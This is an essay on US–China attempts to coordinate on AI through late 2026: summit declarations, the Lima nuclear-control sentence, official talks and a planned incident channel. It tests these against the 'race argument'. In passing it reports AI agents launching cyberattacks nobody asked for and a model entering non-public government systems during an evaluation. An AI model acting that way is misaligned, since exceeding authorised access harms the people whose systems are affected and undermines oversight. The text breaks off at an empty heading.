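# US–China attempts to coordinate on AI, and what they show about the race argument

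## The race argument and what would count against it

American and Chinese companies lead the world in building advanced AI. Since November 2023 the two governments have made joint statements about AI risk and held official talks. Senior scientists from both countries, meeting unofficially, have also agreed on red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that AI systems must never have or show. Over the same period, many in Washington have held that such cooperation can't go very far. They make the race argument, which is that the United States must not slow AI development for safety because China would carry on and overtake it. The argument rests partly on a judgement about technology but mostly on a prediction about cooperation, which can be tested against the three years of dealings between the two countries up to December 2026.

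### Who makes the argument

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. When a reporter asked President Trump about the idea the next day, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails", but not if they meant losing America's edge.

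By then this was settled policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In June 2026, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that the administration "rightly recognizes that America must win the AI race with China". Democrats talk the same way. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

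Trump's version of the argument plays down the danger (he said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen"). Amodei made a stronger version in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He described AI as a threat to humanity from several directions but still called substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop without a real means of enforcement. The one way out he saw was through US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the computing power that uses them. These could hold China back for a few years, and the democracies could use that time to build more carefully.

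Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar proposal in June 2024, to build a lead and then "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that his plan assumes China would let the United States pull ahead, then either accept an American safety regime or succumb to force without unbearable harm. The plan also assumes that the US government would want a safety regime in the first place.

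By September Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that he had done so because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But he had not changed his mind about China, and he still accepts much of the race argument. According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), his condition is that the United States slow down only as far as it can without China catching up.

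### Three premises

The argument breaks into three claims:

1. Catch-up: China is close enough to overtake the United States if the United States slows.
2. Reciprocity: China would not restrain itself in return.
3. Verification: restraint could not be checked. Verification means any means by which one side can check that the other is keeping a commitment.

The race argument needs the catch-up premise plus either the reciprocity premise or the verification premise. If China would never hold back, the US has reason enough to keep going. A cautious government would also keep going if China might hold back but could cheat undetected. Anyone who accepts the catch-up premise but hopes for a deal therefore has to show both that China might reciprocate and that cheating could be detected. The diplomatic record can test these two points, but not the catch-up premise.

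The evidence on whether China can catch up comes mostly from chips and benchmarks, not diplomacy. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the best Chinese models trail American ones by "several months or more", and Chinese labs are short of computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. An Anthropic paper based on the same idea describes one scenario for 2028 in which the democracies keep a commanding lead and another in which China stays level. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* attacked the assumption that the next two years are decisive, noting that Amodei's earlier version of the two scenarios had put the decisive date at 2026–2027. That is a fair criticism of the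 date, but it doesn't change the size of the gap, which on Amodei's reasoning determines how long a one-sided slowdown could last.

The best-known reply to the race argument challenges reciprocity by denying that China is racing at all. In *The most dangerous fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, examined the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China does not, at least in public, talk or behave like a country trying to build superintelligence first, and they point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in light regulation. Washington has not consistently behaved like a racer either, since it has repeatedly loosened its own chip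 controls. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further in one passage, saying that the race that exists is mostly between American companies.

This reply works well against the rhetoric but less well against the argument. The race argument requires only that China would keep going if the United States slowed down, whether or not China is racing today. A country a few months behind could do that without any grand plan for superintelligence. China's behavior while it trails is only indirect evidence of how it would act with a chance to lead. Its intentions are also hard for outsiders to judge because, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes, Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque. Scholars have to infer them from public messaging and successive revisions of the rules.

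China came closer to giving a direct answer in September 2026, when its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering" and Beijing rejected the idea of slowing. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, report this as a real refusal. Singer attributes it to geopolitics, including China's fierce opposition to American containment, and thinks the position may change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Trump had turned down a slowdown that same weekend, so Beijing was not refusing an American offer, and a Chinese official could have cited Trump's refusal as a reason for China to keep racing.

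Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't easily be counted. They ask whether states would accept the monitoring that an agreement needs. They also expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would defeat any scheme that monitors only the big data centres. Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as "nascent". But the premise about verification concerns current tools, and people are asking for better ones. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the government to use its official AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

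### When holding back pays

Another reply, which doesn't depend on China's character, is that racing may not serve even a selfish country's interest. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make the race attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, a race for it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the systems and of undermining liberal democracy. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. People usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

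In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when a race is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries each choose a careful or an accelerated pace. The first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can stand in for human thought on most tasks) receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of coming first, but a careful country facing an accelerated one has only a chance *x*, which is less than a half. Accelerating against a careful rival brings an expected gain of (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a harm of *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is larger, mutual care and mutual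 racing are both stable, and mutual care is better for both countries.

A small example with illustrative numbers shows what this means for diplomacy. Each cell gives the payoff to the side that is choosing.

| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose that racing while the other side holds back is worth 3, and let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is the better choice when *p* is above 2/3. Reassurance therefore matters a great deal, because a government that puts *p* at 1/2 will race, but the same government with the same goals will hold back if it comes to put *p* at 3/4.

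Now suppose that racing while the rival holds back is worth 5. The expected value of racing is then 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* expected from holding back, however likely the rival is to hold back. Even a government certain that its rival would hold back does better by racing, so reassurance would not change its choice.

Verification can change that. Suppose each side catches a cheat with probability *d*, early enough to resume its own programme, so that both end at 2. Cheating a partner who holds back then yields 2*d* + 5(1 − *d*), or 5 − 3*d*, which is less than 4 if *d* exceeds 1/3. Even quite imperfect inspection can therefore remove the gain from cheating. Each side still needs some trust in the other, because a side that holds back and misses the other's cheating ends at 0. If the chance of detection is 1/2, holding back is the better choice only if the partner is more than 2/3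 likely to hold back too, the same threshold as in the milder case.

The weak point is "early enough". Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which the threat of retaliation can sustain a bargain, but only if each country can tell when the other has broken it. Retaliation also becomes impossible once AGI arrives, because that ends the game.

The two sides of the debate disagree about which case is real. "Whoever wins AI wins" implies a very large payoff for racing alone. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes many US policymakers and think tanks as reasoning this way, believing that whoever first reaches something like AGI will turn it into a lasting strategic gain. Katzke and Futerman would put the payoff lower, because a winner who loses control of the technology gains little. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General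 Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding shared, accumulating risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation. Nobody has measured the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume for simplicity that both governments see them alike, but in practice Washington might believe the payoff for racing alone is 5 while Beijing believes it is 3. Washington would then race, and Beijing, expecting that, would race too.

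### Four levels of evidence

Dealings between the two countries can supply four levels of evidence against the race argument, each harder to reach than the one before:

1. The two sides talk.
2. They state a shared principle.
3. One or both accept a costly commitment: a promise that makes a state or company give up something it would otherwise have done.
4. Someone verifies that commitment.

Governments give up almost nothing by holding talks and agreeing to principles, so one that means to race can do both as easily as one that means to hold back. A racing government even has a reason to do so, because in the table above it gets 2 if its rival races too, and 3 or 5 if the rival believes its assurances and holds back. Both kinds of government will take part and sign, so an observer learns little from a signature about which kind signed. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons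 is a shared principle, and its weight as evidence depends on whether either side gave anything up to make it.

Talk still has some value. Governments cannot negotiate limits without meeting, and Abraham and colleagues think cooperation depends on both countries knowing that they share an assessment of the risks. If the payoff from racing alone is only 3, talk might shift the odds enough to matter. If it is 5, only the upper two levels help.

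A commitment that requires a government to give something up is more informative, because a government set on racing would be reluctant to make it. If China gave up some AI capability or practice on condition that the United States did the same, that would cast doubt on the reciprocity premise. If each side could also check the other's compliance, that would cast doubt on the verification premise. A company can offer a means of verification without securing reciprocal limits. Anthropic, for example, has promised to admit outside evaluators, but the limits on pace that they might check still depend on other companies and on governments.

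The race argument would gain support if Washington offered a trade involving major concessions and Beijing refused it, or accepted it and then cheated. If neither government ever proposes such a trade, the lack of major concessions is weak evidence about what China would do in return for one.

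## Joint statements: the Bletchley Declaration and human control of nuclear weapons

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England on the risks of advanced AI. A year later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. In November 2026, by the American account, Trump and Xi agreed on a rule for military operations more generally. None of these statements limits how fast either country develops AI, so they can't refute the race argument by themselves. They are still the best evidence of what the two governments will agree to and how long it takes them to reach agreement.

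### Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is mostly about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The signatories worried about people misusing such models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about "unintended issues of control", where a system does something its makers never meant it to do. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". China has therefore accepted in writing since 2023 that AI could cause a catastrophe by accident. That is some progress if, as Abraham and colleagues argue, cooperation needs a shared assessment of the risks.

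The declaration requires little of its signatories, and it contains no limits on models, deadlines, inspections or penalties. On frontier risks, the signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective" safety policies, which could differ with national circumstances. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and controlling harmful capabilities, promised to support a research network, and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The most concrete task for governments came from a separate agreement, which Sunak (2023) announced as host in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. Every country would nominate experts for an international report on the state of AI science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

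Many in Britain had not wanted China at the summit, but James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had told the Daily Mail the week before that engaging with China "only makes us look weak", HuffPost UK reported. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak in a letter to reconsider the invitation. The Independent quoted her as saying that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) described her letter as part of wide criticism of the invitation.

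Truss was applying the race argument's reciprocity premise to a summit communiqué. After China signed, Sunak said that the people who had opposed inviting it were wrong, and so were those who thought China would never agree to anything. That doesn't really answer Truss, because she had predicted that China would break an agreement, not that it would refuse to sign one. The declaration contains no commitment specific enough for China to break.

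China was absent from the more demanding part of the summit. Britain had invited it to only "parts of the summit", according to CADE's *UK defends decision to invite China to upcoming AI safety summit*. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies and backed joint work on testing new models, before and after release, for dangers to national security and society. The list of participants in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) includes no Chinese ministry or company, and Sunak called the governments involved "like-minded". China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, did not appear at any of that day's public events. Britain did not exclude him from everything, though. One news story was headlined *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023).

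Companies make a modest but real concession when they open an unreleased model to outside testers. But the hosts picked the group, so China's absence from it is no evidence that China would have rejected the same terms.

### Who signed afterwards

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the United States signed the ministers' statement. China attended but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States refused and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, which was also voluntary. Each government has therefore signed three of the four summit texts.

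Neither refusal is strong evidence of a government's intentions. Signing imposes no limits, and a government willing to accept real ones can still reject a text because it dislikes the wording or the host. Vance's speech is better evidence of American intentions than the missing signature. At Seoul, sixteen companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, went further than any of the four texts by promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. That promise could restrict the companies, except that each one sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it.

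The two governments also supported each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations in 2024. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which the General Assembly adopted in March. The United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the Assembly adopted in July. Both passed without a vote and neither is binding, so the two governments exchanged only endorsements. The American resolution also excluded military AI.

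### The road to Lima

The United States had promised to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons before it asked China to do the same. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration committed to involving a human in every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment. In February 2023 American diplomats put a version of the clause into a voluntary declaration on military AI that they hoped many countries would endorse, but they had removed it by November. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's arms control chief, said the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion and she did not want the clause to become a "stumbling block". China had not endorsed the declaration by then, though forty-five other countries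 had, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China*.

That same month Biden met Xi at Woodside, California, and his aides hoped to get the nuclear promise from Xi directly. Joe Wang, a former White House and State Department official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to it. Xi did not agree at Woodside, and the two governments did not set up formal discussions on the point. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggested two reasons the promise might be hard to get. The United States had already bound itself, so it was offering China nothing in return. China may also have shown some "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. On this view, China could dislike the American offer without wanting to let a machine launch its missiles.

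American officials kept asking China to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department said publicly that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", Asia Financial reported. The following month Tarun Chhabra, then technology director at Biden's National Security Council and later Anthropic's witness in the Senate, told a conference in Washington that China did not agree with the American position. According to The Washington Times (2024), Chinese officials had rejected it during the Geneva talks on AI in May. This is an American account of a closed meeting, and it doesn't make clear whether the Chinese objected to the principle or to signing up to it. At the same conference Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said that China was reluctant to discuss anything that might suggest limits on its growing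 arsenal, but might be willing to talk about AI.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi jointly endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout, its official summary of the meeting. China's readout included the same point, so there is no dispute about what the two leaders agreed. The American readout adds that both stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The word "responsible" is a little surprising, because Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, had told Breaking Defense a year earlier that China often resists it as politically loaded.

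A reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, how this fitted with China's refusal a few months earlier to sign a text on military AI at a conference in Seoul. Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now, according to the briefing transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (Sullivan, 2024). After leaving office, Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He wrote that Chinese officials were sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so by agreeing China would open some "daylight" between itself and Moscow.

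### What the sentence covers

The sentence agreed in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is narrower than the commitment the United States had already made alone in 2022, which covers the actions that inform and carry out such a decision.

That matters because AI is likely to be used in nuclear command systems well before anyone gives it the authority to launch. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way, and recommends one of three responses to a president who has minutes to choose. If the president picks that response, a human has made the decision and both countries have kept their word, even though everything the president knew came from the AI system. The Lima text does not cover early warning and advice of this kind. It also does not cover the use of AI to find an enemy's mobile missiles and submarines, which could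 make a country fear losing its weapons in a first strike.

The leaders didn't define "human control" either. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that can launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead, and The Washington Times notes that it reportedly remains in use. A government could argue either way about whether a leader who switches on such a system in advance controls the decision to use the weapons. China has already used a narrow definition in UN talks on autonomous weapons, covering only systems that have no human oversight and that nobody can shut off. Breaking Defense points out that this has let China claim to support a ban while leaving out the vast majority of autonomous systems a military might want to build.

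Biden and Xi also didn't agree on any way to check compliance. Sullivan himself thinks checking would be much harder than with missiles, partly because outsiders can't easily determine everything an algorithm can do. Nuclear command systems would be an especially bad place to start, since they are among the last things either military would show the other.

### What it cost

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons was not a bargain. In their view, each country had its own reasons to keep humans in charge and did not make its restraint depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. MacCarthy and Schonander mean this as praise, and offer it as a model for later understandings between the two governments. But if they are right, the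 sentence provides almost no evidence about reciprocity, because each country would have kept humans in charge whatever the other did.

China's refusal in Geneva, and the year it took to persuade it, might suggest that it did not already hold the principle. The refusal has two possible explanations. China may have wanted to keep open the option of automating part of its nuclear forces, in which case it gave something up in Lima. Or it may have had no such plans and seen no reason to endorse an American slogan, in which case the year was spent on wording and diplomacy. Sullivan's explanation, which emphasizes Chinese suspicion and Russian displeasure, fits the second better. Nobody outside the Chinese government can rule out the first, because China's plans for AI in nuclear command are unknown.

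The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, since it had made a broader promise two years before. Sullivan also told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. If China annoyed Russia by agreeing, it made a real diplomatic sacrifice, but it did not give up any AI capability, which is the kind of concession that matters to someone who thinks China would never slow down.

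Sullivan defends the sentence for what it might lead to. He told reporters in Lima that "you need to start somewhere" and build up from basic principles. In 2026 he argued that the sentence had shown that the two countries could manage risks together while competing hard. This is a reasonable reading of what happened between June and November 2024, when China went from reportedly refusing to agreeing to a text, without any American concession that either side has made public. The shift is evidence against the view that Beijing will never agree to anything Washington proposes. But Lima was a first step only if others follow, and Sullivan had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would continue the work.

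### Shenzhen

Two years later the Trump administration announced an agreement that sounded bigger. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI since September. Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

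Later in the same interview, Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is a narrower rule than requiring humans to take part in *any* military decision made with AI. The broader rule would be a large concession, because both countries would have to give up weapons that choose their own targets, and perhaps air defences that fire faster than a person can react. The narrower one would probably not require either military to change anything, since generals and politicians already start wars and large attacks. Bessent did not say what counts as "major", or whether a human who approves a list of targets hours before an attack is still "involved" in it.

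The Chinese account contains neither version. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's view of what both countries should do, not as something Trump had accepted. It reported that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. A fuller Xinhua version, which appeared in Guangming Online under the same title (2026), has Trump calling for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Neither article mentions military decisions.

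Xi had already urged keeping AI "under human control" at the White House in September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi used much the same words in October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). It may be that Xi repeated his usual line, Trump agreed with it, and Bessent turned the exchange into a military agreement. Or the leaders may have discussed military decisions and China preferred not to say so publicly. The public record doesn't show which happened. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the same point on the day of the meeting. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that, nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

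Even on Bessent's account, the understanding does not restrain the AI race. He said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could turn the military understanding into an agreed text.

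## Government talks: Geneva in 2024 and the dialogue restarted in 2026

Agreeing on limits to AI would take officials months of work on definitions, tests and inspections, much longer than two presidents need to endorse a principle. The two governments have tried twice to get officials talking. American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, then held no official AI talks for more than two years. The Trump administration restarted the dialogue in 2026, and in September the two sides agreed to add an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Neither government has publicly offered to limit its own AI in any of these talks.

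### Geneva

The Geneva meeting grew out of the November 2023 summit at Woodside, where Biden and Xi affirmed the need for government experts to discuss the risks of advanced AI, according to the White House. In the May 2026 newspaper article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Sullivan recalled that Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi seemed convinced in private that the technology required some cooperation, but felt much less urgency than the Americans.

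On 14 May 2024 in Geneva, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led a US team from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator, the state planning agency and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

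The two governments issued separate readouts and no joint text. The newsletter Geopolitechs published the Chinese one with a translation.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | US restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
| Global rules | Keep building consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The United Nations should take the leading role |
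| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the leaders agreed at Woodside |

The Chinese text records one shared conclusion, that AI brings both opportunities and risks. Geopolitechs summed up the day as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome". *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, described a meeting of mid-level officials for which both countries had set low expectations, and saw its main value as a precedent. It also warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks. No second round took place, and Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026) still counted Geneva as the last official AI dialogue between the two countries.

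### Why Geneva led nowhere

Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Americans had arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. By their account, the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as a largely theoretical worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan thought this was because Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought they sincerely found loss of control a bit abstract, because China cared more about using AI across its economy than about building AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was either uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He thinks China had fallen behind without choosing to.

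MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. This doesn't fit the readouts very well. Both governments list Chinese technical ministries among the participants, and the two American leaders were policy officials themselves. The readouts name only the institutions, so the ministries may have sent diplomats from their international offices instead of engineers. But the US Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, also took part, so even a Chinese delegation made up entirely of engineers would have had the same reason to raise the controls.

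The dispute over export controls is the better-supported explanation, because it appears in both the participants' account and China's readout, but it doesn't explain the whole two-year gap. Sullivan says he told the incoming Trump team to pick up the dialogue and that they "didn't seem particularly interested", so from January 2025, at least, the lack of talks was partly Washington's choice. Geneva is also weak evidence that China would refuse to restrain itself in return, because nothing in either readout suggests that the Americans proposed a limit for both countries.

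### Mythos and the restart

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave selected organisations access to strengthen their defences, and later expanded the scheme to 150 organisations in 15 countries. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, none of the original participants was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Remler said that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the heads of the largest American banks to discuss the banks' weaknesses, then advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release.

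Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said its purpose was to develop a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. He also said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

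That last claim can't be the full explanation, because the United States was also ahead in May 2024, when the Chinese side showed little interest. By 2026, however, an American company had demonstrated a specific danger that threatened Chinese banks as much as American ones. China's position in the race may still have contributed. Remler noted that the leaders of its top labs had been complaining about their shortage of computing power and that some said they might never catch up.

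Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May that there was "almost no support" among policymakers in Washington for formal talks on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race. In July Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, defended dialogue for a reason other than safety. She said it was a way to learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities, and she mentioned exploiting them (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument might persuade American hawks, but it would also confirm the suspicion that Sullivan described. Chinese commentators were already saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and that more controls would follow (Asia Times, 2026).

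The officials' talks finally took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, despite its headline. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended almost the opposite in July. They wanted technical experts to take part and export controls kept out of the talks.

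Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September both governments published statements on the outcome. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by" November, while China said "in" November. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text calls it AI.

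### What happens after an alert

Bessent explained the plan in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel has the narrower purpose of letting either government quickly alert the other when one of its models causes a serious incident.

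For that to work, four things have to happen:

1. A company notices that its model has done something dangerous and tells its own government.
2. The government decides that the incident is serious enough to report.
3. An official contacts a counterpart in the other capital.
4. The other government works out what the message means and decides what to do.

The two governments have publicly agreed only that there should be a line for the third step. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what would qualify as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The article also describes a June 2026 case that shows why these details matter. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics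 service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records.

If a Chinese company's model did the same to an American agency, it isn't clear that Beijing would have to say anything, since nobody's records would have been exposed. If the agency discovered the intrusion first, it might well suspect Chinese state hackers. Christopher LaRoche, whose argument EconoTimes summarises, worries that a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack in this way. A quick call from Beijing could prevent the mistake, but only if Washington believed the explanation. A government that had ordered the attack could also call and blame a runaway model, so the line would need an agreed way to support an explanation with evidence.

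Some of the most detailed public suggestions for filling these gaps came from China. After the Washington summit, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account with links to the state broadcaster CCTV, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which set out what the November talks could cover. It cited people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said the September talks had left too little time for specifics. It proposed that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

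A duty to report, with a penalty for silence, would be a commitment with a modest downside for each government, which would have to admit embarrassing failures to its main rival. The channel announced in September includes no such duty. Even if it did, it would do little for verification, because an alert line depends on what each side chooses to disclose, and a government secretly breaking a limit on AI development would not report the violation.

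### The missing November round

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. A week later, neither government had announced a separate date for the dialogue itself.

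Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November mentions no session of the AI dialogue. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the talks should cover next, still had a caption saying that the next round was due in November. Officials may have met quietly in the last week of the month. The White House could also count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange it had promised "by" November. If officials did not meet, the dialogue missed the only deadline the two governments had set for it. A short delay after a summit would not prove bad faith, however.

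### From "theoretical" to a threat to survival

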